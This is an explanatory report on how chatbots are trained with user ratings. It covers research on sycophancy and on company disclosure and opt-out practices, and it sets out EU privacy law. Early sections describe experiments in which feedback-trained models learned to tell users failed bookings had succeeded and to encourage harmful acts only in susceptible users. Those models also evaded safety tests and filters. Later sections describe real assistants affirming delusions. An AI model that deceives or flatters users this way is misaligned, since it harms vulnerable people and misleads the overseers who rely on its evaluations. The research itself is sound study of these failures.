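Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulation how badly user approval can mislead training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they took a small Llama model that had already been through safety training and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

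Researchers trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users in four settings. In the first, users asked it to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the second setting, which resembled therapy, users who wanted to return to drugs or commit theft rated encouragement highly, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In the third, it learned to agree with extreme political views, and in the fourth, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful things that users were considering. These behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training.

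Not everyone who confides in a chatbot is likely to reward bad advice, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. Those users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could still identify the susceptible users when the descriptions didn't openly call them gullible.

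Such a model would probably look like an improvement in an A/B test of average approval. If the susceptible 2% of users approved 90% of its replies instead of half, and everyone else rated as before, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem, because the model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored no differently from the original model.

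The simulation does not show how many real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions themselves, and they concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. The models were small, though the same behaviours appeared in a larger one with 27 billion parameters. The experiment does establish that training can find a small group of susceptible users without anyone intending it to.

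Williams and colleagues also explain why paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But users have often described their fears, plans and opinions to the model just before they rate its reply.

### How people rate replies that may harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar gap between approval and benefit in real conversations with Claude. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used a language model to classify conversations by what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that the user will come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the AI, or let it make a choice that should reflect the user's own values. In a typical serious case of the first kind, a user suspects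 that relatives and officials are spying on him, and the chatbot keeps replying "CONFIRMED".

Severe cases are rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in conversations on personal subjects, appearing in around 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

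The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it is not merely because people who discuss their relationships rate more generously than people who discuss code.

Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had actually been harmed by letting the AI act or judge for them in ways that went against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and come back regretting it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, because these users didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

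This fits the idea that ratings mislead because users give them too early, but the evidence is partly circular. The classifier identified harmful actions largely from expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to leave a thumbs-up. It identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from happy users. The higher approval for conversations that were merely risky isn't circular in this way, but nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply.

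In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone they knew and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and half talked to one that disapproved. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot were surer afterwards that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

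The confidence interval around that 0.46 implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points. So if we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the endorsing chatbot would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time. A reward model could easily learn this modest preference from enough ratings.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that took the poster's side or one that did not. They preferred the supportive reply, although the dispute wasn't theirs. This suggests that paid raters who put themselves in the user's place, as their instructions may ask them to, could share some of this bias.

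Participants in the scenario experiments also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. People often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". They thought they were approving of an impartial opinion, which helps to explain the ratings.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing replies only with disapproving ones, because readers tended to take neutral replies as support. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a taste for flattery. The distinction matters little for training, since a model can raise its score by avoiding criticism or by adding praise.

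Users' ratings can also fail to show that an AI is influencing their decisions. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three comparable stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't, and they tended to move towards the AI's ranking. Yet tailoring made no detectable difference to their ratings of the AI's quality, correctness and trustworthiness, so those ratings alone would have given little sign of its influence. With about 120 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference as small as the one Cheng and colleagues found. There was also no right ranking, so moving towards the AI's did people no obvious harm.

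### Whether other rewards can hold approval in check

User ratings are useful to companies because users know what they were trying to do. After the rollback, OpenAI still said that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Users also helped expose the faulty GPT-4o update, since OpenAI lists their feedback among the signals it was watching that weekend. But employees were interpreting that feedback, whereas training had used the same kind of feedback as a score to increase. A company can read complaints to find failures without rewarding the model for being liked.

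Users can report only the failures they notice. They will spot code that doesn't run or an answer to the wrong question, but the simulated travellers approved of bookings that did not exist. Users therefore have the greatest advantage over paid raters on tasks where they can check the result. The advantage is smaller in personal advice, where the bias towards agreement matters most.

Separate rewards for honesty and safety may stop a model from exploiting users' approval. OpenAI's account partly supports this, because its primary reward had been preventing such exploitation until the update weakened it. Williams and colleagues tried two related safeguards. First, they mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it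 was. Second, they used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made bookings. However, the model then learned to steer people away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude, such as a user asking it to decide whether he was a good person. For each prompt they generated 32 replies and picked the one the reward model scored highest from larger and larger samples. If the model scored disempowering replies higher than others, they should have become more common among the picks as the samples grew, and rarer if it scored them lower. Their share barely changed.

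This is better than the users' own ratings, which leaned towards such conversations. But a neutral reward can't offset a biased one. In the invented example above, flattery lost at first because the primary reward took 2 points away from it. If the primary reward had been indifferent, flattery would have won at any positive weight on thumbs:

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 3 = +0.9$$

The test used artificial prompts and a noisy classifier, so it is only a rough guide to how that reward model behaves in real training. Still, it suggests that developers need a reward that specifically penalises telling people what they want to hear, not just a general reward for good behaviour.

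Penalising agreeable replies in training can go too far. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Many people complained about flattery, but some who were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation had deliberately sought affirmation and valued it. Although their appreciation doesn't show that the support helped in the long run, it does show that a developer can't fix the problem by treating every agreeable reply as a fault.

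OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help when users regret what they did, because someone who sends a disastrous message may stop using the product. It would help less when people never discover the mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had taken on false beliefs still held them, even after ending relationships or losing money because of them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people more willing to come back. A company that measured satisfaction by whether users returned could still reward flattery, over a longer period.

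### What users can't allow for

A user who doesn't know that training rewards approval has less reason to doubt a chatbot's praise. If ChatGPT calls her business plan brilliant, she may take this as an assessment of the plan, when it could partly reflect what earlier users liked to hear. The Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues had become suspicious and checked by asking other chatbots the same question, submitting ideas they knew were bad, or posing as a different person to see whether the answer changed.

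Knowing more about an AI's reply doesn't always protect people from its influence. In one of the scenario experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and gave it lower ratings, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much. The people ranking stocks noticed that the AI had tailored its arguments and was influencing them, but they still moved towards its choice. Neither experiment told people that users' approval helps to train such systems, which is a more specific reason for doubt. Telling them might make them more sceptical of praise, or they might agree that flattery is a general problem and still believe a particular compliment.

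People who decline to rate anything can still get a model shaped by other people's ratings. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update, and the model had one default personality for all of them. OpenAI did not announce the change in advance because it had expected it to be subtle. Someone who asked ChatGPT the weekend of the update whether to quit a job or confront a relative could not have known that the model had just become more likely to agree.

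## What companies say and what users understand

Most companies that train on ratings disclose it, usually on a help page. Few say much more than that a user's data "may" help improve a model. Surveys and interviews suggest that most chatbot users have heard that their chats can train models, but that far fewer know how to prevent it.

### Ratings after an opt-out

Suppose the woman with the landlord switched off training in ChatGPT's settings a year ago. Her thumbs-up on the draft email still lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation. OpenAI says on its help page that people who have opted out "can still choose to provide feedback". She chose to rate the email, but unless she had read that page, she didn't knowingly choose to let OpenAI train on the conversation.

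Companies differ on this point, and several leave it unclear.

| | Trains on consumer chats by default | May train on a rated chat after an opt-out | Keeps a rated chat for | Date of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No period given | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Implied | Up to 5 years | December 2025 |
| Google | Yes, while saving activity | Implied | Up to 3 years if reviewed | February 2026 |
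| xAI (Grok) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | February 2026 |
| Meta | Yes, with no clear opt-out | Unclear | Unclear | May 2025 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | May 2025 |
| Cursor | Only with Privacy Mode off | Unclear | No period given | September 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, since April 2026 | No | No period given | March 2026 |

The entries for Meta and Microsoft are the oldest. They come from *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, for which King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the companies' policies in May 2025. OpenAI's help page was marked "Updated: 3 days ago" and Anthropic's "Updated this week", so users couldn't tell from either label whether the rules had changed since they last rated something.

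X, where many people use xAI's assistant Grok, makes the same exception to its opt-out as OpenAI. If someone who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, X and xAI may train on that conversation. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) found this exception on X's help page but not beside the opt-out switch. He describes these users as unknowingly consenting again with each conversation they rate.

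According to Christakis, Google leaves new chats out of training when a setting called Keep Activity is off and the user submits no feedback. This implies that rating a chat can allow Google to train on it even with the setting off. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks policy changes, reproduces a clause under which Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversation for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Google (2025) warned that clearing one's activity doesn't delete chats that human reviewers have seen, because Google stores them separately. Google's privacy page (2026), last updated on 26 October, has an entry headed "How does Google use my feedback?"

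In *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic tells consumers that it may train on their feedback, and that it removes the link to their user ID before using the feedback. It doesn't say whether this applies to people who have opted out of training. But it treats ratings separately from the training setting and doesn't exempt those people, so the natural reading is that a rating overrides the opt-out. Anthropic also promises not to use Incognito chats to improve Claude, but doesn't say what happens if someone rates one.

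The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* is clearer. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats by default but may if an employee clicks a thumbs button. An administrator can switch off the rating buttons for the whole organisation, an option Anthropic doesn't mention for consumers.

A company may need to see a conversation to act on a complaint about it. That is a good reason to let staff read the conversation, but training on it is a further step. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, doesn't have this exception. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), dated 25 March, the company announced that it would train on individual users' data from 24 April unless they opted out. GitHub lists thumbs ratings as part of that data and doesn't train on any of it if a user opts out.

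### Anthropic's change of terms

Before September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users opted in or submitted feedback, so rating a response was one of the few ways an ordinary conversation with Claude could enter a training set. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would start training on these chats unless users switched off a setting called "Help Improve Claude".

Existing users saw the setting in a form they had to complete by 28 September to accept the new terms. It was on by default, so anyone who accepted without changing it agreed to training. New users see the choice when they sign up. Christakis considers this one of the more visible opt-outs among the chatbots he examined. Yet Anthropic's help page lists, among the conditions for using chats, that "You choose to allow us" to do so. A reader could easily take this to mean that training is off until she turns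 it on. (King and colleagues describe the change correctly in the body of their paper but backwards in a footnote, so even specialists can mix up opting in and opting out.)

The same setting determines how long Anthropic keeps chats, which is up to five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not. Deleting a conversation overrides the longer period. Someone who opts out and then rates a reply can extend the storage of that conversation from 30 days to as long as five years. According to Christakis, reopening an old chat also makes it subject to the current setting, so a conversation from before the change can become available for training.

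Even if a user opts out, Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety software flags to train the models that detect misuse.

### Where users would have to look

King and colleagues studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy, following the links to related documents, and opening new accounts to see what users encounter. They coded the documents by hand against a scheme based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

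They concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot itself, because its written policies didn't mention training. Nearly all the companies disclosed some practices only in secondary documents, and the team had to read six to understand OpenAI's practices. Companies generally exclude business customers' chats from training unless those customers opt in.

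Among the companies King and colleagues studied, only Anthropic and Google explicitly identified user feedback as training data in their policies. Meta did not, although a team there trained its chatbot on users' heart reactions in 2025. Someone who read Meta's policies carefully could have learned that their chats might be used to train a model, but not that their heart reactions might be used too.

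OpenAI is also in the "not specified" group, which is odd given what it now says about rated conversations. A possible reason is that OpenAI says it may train on the *conversation* attached to a rating but doesn't say what it does with the rating itself. OpenAI did describe its use of ratings when it explained the failed GPT-4o update, but someone checking her privacy settings would be unlikely to look there.

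Christakis compared what the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek told consumers, using policies, help pages, settings screens and announcements he collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. He left out Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI because they are built into larger products with their own data practices. He reports that training by default is now the norm, though for DeepSeek he couldn't establish from public documents how the default works or where users can opt out. All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Google warns users about this within the chatbot's interface.

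Neither audit had access to the companies' internal practices, and "may" can mean anything from rarely to always. King and colleagues assume that a company does whatever it reserves the right to do unless it explicitly rules it out. That assumption is reasonable as a warning to users, but it is weak evidence of what companies do. Companies could resolve the uncertainty by disclosing their practices, but some don't. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* of December 2025, for example, xAI scored 0 on a question about the main sources of usage data it trains on.

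How companies describe the choice may also affect what users choose. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", and King and colleagues criticise this as an attempt to make users feel guilty for opting out. The criticism is fair, because the label presents the company's interest as a public good and doesn't mention the data the user gives up. However, the label does indicate that the result reaches other people, so someone who thinks she is only training her own assistant could learn more from it than from many privacy policies.

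Some users will ask the chatbot itself what happens to their data. On 23 February 2026, Christakis asked each of the five chatbots whether unpublished academic ideas from a chat could leak to other users. All five first called the risk very low or negligible, then acknowledged that training could let ideas from one conversation influence another. A user who read only the first line would have been reassured. Christakis stresses that chatbots are unreliable sources on their makers' data practices.

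### What companies say about behaviour

Companies say less about user behaviour that they treat as a judgement of the AI's output than they do about ratings. GitHub, the most specific of the eight companies, lists suggestions that the user accepted or modified and the user's "navigation patterns", so a developer who reads the notice can learn that keeping a suggested edit may help to train Copilot.

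Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* calls similar behaviour "editor actions" and says the company may use them to train models when Privacy Mode is off. Its engineers have explained elsewhere how they turn accepted suggestions and surviving edits into rewards, but a developer who read only the notice might think the phrase meant ordinary usage statistics. The wording was still in place on 9 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *cursor data use privacy overview*, before the product became Grok Build in November.

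Cursor's notice doesn't say whether Privacy Mode is on by default. *Cursor*, a guide by the consultancy Equal Experts, says that people on the free and Pro plans have to turn it on themselves. Cursor's privacy policy, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, allows training on prompts and suggestions only if the user has agreed to it, has reported them (as feedback, for example), or has triggered a security review. If both are right, Cursor may be counting leaving Privacy Mode off as agreement. The policy also doesn't make clear whether Cursor can train on feedback from someone who has Privacy Mode on.

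X warns that opting out stops xAI from training Grok on a person's conversations with it, but that Grok will still learn from how people use other features it powers, such as X's recommendations. Someone who opts out therefore still supplies signals by scrolling through recommended posts. Microsoft's policy, as King and colleagues quote it, covers training on "interactions with ads".

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their training data mainly as content and conversations. This description is broad enough to include a follow-up such as "no, that's wrong", since it is part of the chat. But neither company explains on its help page that a complaint could be used to judge the previous reply. OpenAI also doesn't mention on its page that people switch between models, although it said when it launched GPT-5 that it was using those switches to train ChatGPT's router.

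Even GitHub doesn't explain what accepting a suggestion counts towards. It tells users that their data will help its models produce more accurate and secure code, and cites higher acceptance rates after training on Microsoft employees' data as evidence. Developers can accept insecure code, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the code is more secure. Developers who knew that acceptance mattered might check suggestions more carefully before accepting them.

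### What users know

In 2025, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point*, reported a survey of 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. They recruited participants through the research platform Prolific without mentioning privacy, so as not to attract people who were already worried about it. Many more participants knew about training than knew what they could do about it:

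| | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Had heard that companies may train models on chats | 75.8% |
| Had heard that a company's staff may read chats | 39.8% |
| Knew that they could opt out of training | 28.9% |
| Had opted out | 7.1% |

The first figure may overstate what people understand. Some participants in a pilot study didn't know what training a model meant, so the researchers put a definition at the start of the survey. Participants then read a short scenario and said whether they had heard of the practice before, which is easier than explaining it unprompted. The researchers suspect that many were thinking of a company using data to improve its app in a general way.

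The sample was also well educated, with 71% holding a degree. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of having heard about training were about a fifth as high for people whose education had stopped at high school as for people with a bachelor's degree. If 80% of the graduates had heard of it, about 46% of the high-school group would have. Awareness among the general public could therefore be well below 76%.

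Christakis cites this survey for the finding that 76% of users lacked a basic understanding of chatbot privacy risks, but elsewhere in the same paper he credits that figure to a different study. In the survey's own results on training, 76% is the share of people who had heard of it.

Many of those who knew about training misunderstood what opting out does. Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock-up of the setting and asked what it would do. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that it would keep future data out of training but leave what the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove the influence of their past data, and 10% thought it would do nothing. Random guessing would have split the wrong answers more evenly, so many people probably expected opting out to work retroactively. About 43% thought deleting their chats would remove the influence of their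 past data, either immediately or within days. Someone who regrets a thumbs-up may therefore think she can undo its effect even after a model has trained on it.

Lack of awareness explains only part of the low opt-out rate. Participants worried less about training than about any of the other nine scenarios, and 74% were unconcerned or only slightly concerned. Only 15 people had opted out, about a quarter of those who knew they could. If everyone learned about the option and behaved like those who already knew, the rate might rise from 7% to about 25%. Even 25% is probably too high, since people who care about privacy are more likely to have found the setting.

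How much training concerns people depends on what information they have in mind. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which fewer than 29% accepted companies training on health information from chats. Someone who agrees to training in general may not agree to it for a particular conversation, which is what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click submits.

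Malki and colleagues mainly measured whether people know that companies record their chats and use them for training. They didn't test whether people know what the training changes, and none of their ten scenarios involved ratings.

### What users think their feedback does

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), Zhang, Jia and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users, some with technical backgrounds, and asked them to explain how the system works and improves.

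Eight of the 19 thought their input helped the system judge the quality of its answers. They expected it to give more answers like the ones users had rated highly, which is roughly how a reward signal works. But they tended to overlook that it might also learn from what they had written. One couldn't see how a postcode in her prompt could affect a later answer.

Ten others thought of their input as training data and could more easily imagine the model repeating it to a stranger. The remaining participant gave no clear answer. Both views are partly right, because the model can learn from both the score and the text of a rated conversation. Users who think only about the score will underestimate the risk to their privacy, and those who think only about the text may not realise that they are influencing how the model behaves.

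Two of the ten believed they were training a personal model. One had noticed ChatGPT's answers improving during a conversation and assumed it was learning about her. ChatGPT was using the earlier messages in the conversation, which requires no training. The other hesitated to share her account in case someone else's questions spoiled the training.

Another participant liked to test ChatGPT with "all kinds of wild things" and wanted to exclude those conversations from training so that they wouldn't damage the shared model. If a company offered only an account-wide opt-out and he used it, the company would lose his serious conversations too.

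Fourteen of the 19 hadn't known that they could opt out. At the time, the switch in ChatGPT's settings also turned off chat history, which put several people off using it. OpenAI offered a form that let people opt out and keep their history, but it was in a help article that none of them found unaided. OpenAI has since separated the two choices. According to Christakis, Google still combines them, so turning off Keep Activity also stops Gemini from saving chats beyond a short period.

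The interviews show some of the beliefs users hold, but they had too few participants to show how common those beliefs are. ChatGPT was also new in 2023, so people may understand it better now. Ratings came up in the interviews, but neither the interviews nor the British survey reported whether users knew that clicking thumbs up or down could submit a whole conversation or override an opt-out. Knowing this matters most to the small group who have opted out, because they have already told the company not to train on their conversations.

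### What makes training more acceptable

For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which an organisation received their conversations. The scenarios varied at random in who received the chats, where and why, what the chats contained, whether the user had consented or knew, and whether the chats were anonymised or had personal details removed. Participants rated how appropriate each use was on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

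The recipient and purpose of the data made no detectable difference to the ratings. They were no higher when the recipient was a hospital rather than a big technology company, and no lower when the purpose was to train future models rather than improve the user's experience. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details each raised the ratings slightly. Collecting the data without telling people lowered the average rating by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent beforehand. Leaving personal details in lowered it by 2.0 points, and not anonymising the chats lowered it by 1.4.

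These effects are small compared with the differences between individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of 31 points. If we picked one rating at random from the scenarios with consent and one from those in which nobody told the user, the first would be higher only about 54% of the time. By the study's estimates, even with all three safeguards, people would on average consider it somewhat inappropriate for a big technology company to train future models on people's chats. The average rating would be about 42, compared with about 35 with none of the safeguards.

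Telling people that their data had been collected did almost as well as asking them first, and the 0.4-point difference could easily be chance. This doesn't show that a notice is as good as consent, because participants learned about the data collection by reading the scenarios, whereas many real users never see the notice. The scenarios also described imaginary transfers to outside organisations and didn't mention ratings.

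The same participants were fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history in return for more personalised responses, with an average of 63 out of 100. The scenarios offered them nothing in return, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, people may be more willing to accept a use of their data that improves their own service than one that mainly benefits a company or strangers. If so, a user who wrongly believes that her thumbs-up trains only her own assistant may be agreeing to something she would otherwise refuse.

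## What the law requires companies to disclose

A company that trains a model on users' thumbs-up ratings has to tell European users that it does so, but in the United States it mainly has to avoid misleading users. Neither legal system clearly requires the company to explain what the model learns from the ratings, although a California law comes closer to requiring this than the main European rules for chatbots do.

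Suppose the woman with the landlord lives in Dublin. She gives the draft email a thumbs-up from her own account, and the company turns the rating into a reward signal.

### Telling her the purpose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about an identifiable person. This includes a rating stored against a user's account and the conversation attached to it. When a company collects this data from a user, Article 13 requires it to tell them "the purposes of the processing", the legal basis for it, how long the company will keep the data or how it will decide that, and what rights they have. Article 12 requires the company to use "clear and plain language".

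The regulation doesn't settle how specific a purpose must be. "To improve our services", "to train our models" and "to make replies more like the ones users rate highly" could all describe how a company uses the same thumbs-up. In 2018 European regulators adopted guidelines that give "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of bad practice, because readers can't tell what the services are or how their data will help. The guidelines also advise against words like "may". Under these guidelines, much of what AI companies publish about training is too vague. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and "we train our models on your ratings" would probably satisfy most regulators, even though it doesn't explain that such training favours replies people like.

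Article 13 of the GDPR requires companies to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The duty is aimed at decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as software refusing someone a loan. A company that trains a model on a user's thumbs-up makes no decision about that user, so the duty probably doesn't apply.

### Consent or legitimate interest

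The company also needs a legal basis for using the rating, and the realistic choices are consent and legitimate interest. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Legitimate interest doesn't require her agreement, but the company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that her interests and rights don't outweigh it. AI companies often rely on this basis for training, although its use has been legally contested, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes.

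The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training AI models, depending on the case. One factor is whether people could reasonably expect the use, and the board warned that publishing the information the GDPR requires isn't enough by itself to create that expectation. With ratings, a help page can disclose that a thumbs-up submits the whole conversation while hardly anyone who clicks it expects that.

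If a company relies on legitimate interest, a user can also object under Article 21 of the GDPR "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop using the person's data unless it has "compelling legitimate grounds" to continue. It must bring this right to users' attention separately from other information. The European Data Protection Board suggested a stronger safeguard: letting people opt out before training starts, without giving a reason. The training switches in chatbot settings resemble this opt-out.

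A thumbs-up that overrides a user's training opt-out is harder to reconcile with the GDPR. Christakis recommends making opt-outs "feedback-proof". If the company treats the click as consent, the user must have known what she was agreeing to, and she can't learn that from an unexplained thumb icon. If it relies on legitimate interest, her earlier opt-out looks like an objection that still stands. A help page explaining the exception is a poor defence if she would have had to go looking for it.

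Two cases suggest that courts may be more accommodating to companies than some regulators are. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for the training, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The group had asked for an urgent order, and no further appeal was possible in those proceedings. The decision is only a rough guide to rated chats, because people who post publicly expect strangers to read what they write.

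In the other case, Italy's privacy regulator announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. The regulator had found, among other things, that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis and didn't inform people adequately. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

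The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part that changes deadlines in the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal.

According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wanted the GDPR to state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI. It also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers, would no longer count as personal for a company that could not re-identify the people concerned. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that this would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

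A May 2026 compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, deleted both the AI provision and the proposed change to the definition of personal data, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). When the Council agreed its position on 21 October, it restored the AI provision as Article 88bis but left the existing definition of personal data unchanged. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that, so the existing GDPR still governs a user's thumbs-up.

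People disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. According to KIberblick, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because that test is part of legitimate interest. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* that the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. They disagree about whether the article would establish only that training is a legitimate interest, or also that this interest normally outweighs those of the people concerned.

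KIberblick and noyb also differ over the safeguards. KIberblick reports that the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, while noyb says the reference to that right only restates existing law. For training based on legitimate interest, noyb is correct, since Article 21 already applies. But the right doesn't currently cover processing based on consent or a contract, so if KIberblick is right, the Council would extend it.

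The Council's version is weaker on disclosure than the Commission's. The Commission's draft listed "enhanced transparency" and an unconditional right to object among the safeguards for AI training. According to noyb, the Council's text refers instead to the GDPR's existing rights and duties. If the Council's version became law, companies would have a firmer legal basis for using users' ratings but no new duty to explain that use.

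The Council also added an article on pseudonymised data. Under it, if the company replaced her name with a code and passed her rating to another developer that couldn't work out who she was, the rating wouldn't count as personal data for that developer. A contractor processing ratings on the company's behalf would still be bound by the GDPR.

Her conversation might also mention a health problem that the cold flat had made worse. The Council's text would allow such sensitive data in training data only if it was there incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. A chatbot company could struggle to call health data incidental when it knows many users ask about their symptoms.

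### The AI Act's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary must follow a template that includes a section on data from users. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), this section covers data collected through interactions with all of a provider's products, including its AI models.

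The summary must also cover every stage of training, "including model alignment and fine-tuning". Companies mostly use ratings at that stage, so a company that trains on them should disclose this user data. The explicit mention of alignment makes it hard to exclude ratings on the grounds that a thumbs-up is a judgement about content rather than content itself, or that it trains only the separate reward model. But if the company used a rating only in an A/B test, it didn't train on the rating and probably wouldn't have to include it.

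Companies have to disclose little detail. The notice refers to "minimal information about user data" and doesn't require companies to disclose the exact mix of their sources. It also protects as confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which seems to include the weight a company gives to thumbs ratings. A company could therefore disclose that it trains on user interactions without separating prompts from ratings or explaining how it uses either.

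The summary also has a different audience from a privacy notice. The Commission hopes it will help users understand how companies have used their data, but it is a public document about a model, and a user is unlikely to see it before she clicks. The company must still give her the information that the GDPR requires.

Companies were slow to publish these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU couldn't enforce it until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duty began. The EU can now fine companies that violate the duty up to 3% of worldwide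 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Recommenders and search engines

The rule for recommender systems is more specific. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, requires platforms to set out in their terms "the main parameters used in their recommender systems". These must include the criteria that matter most in determining what a user sees, according to the text of the article in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Platforms must also explain the parameters' relative importance, but they don't have to list every parameter. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent and user ratings as examples of parameters.

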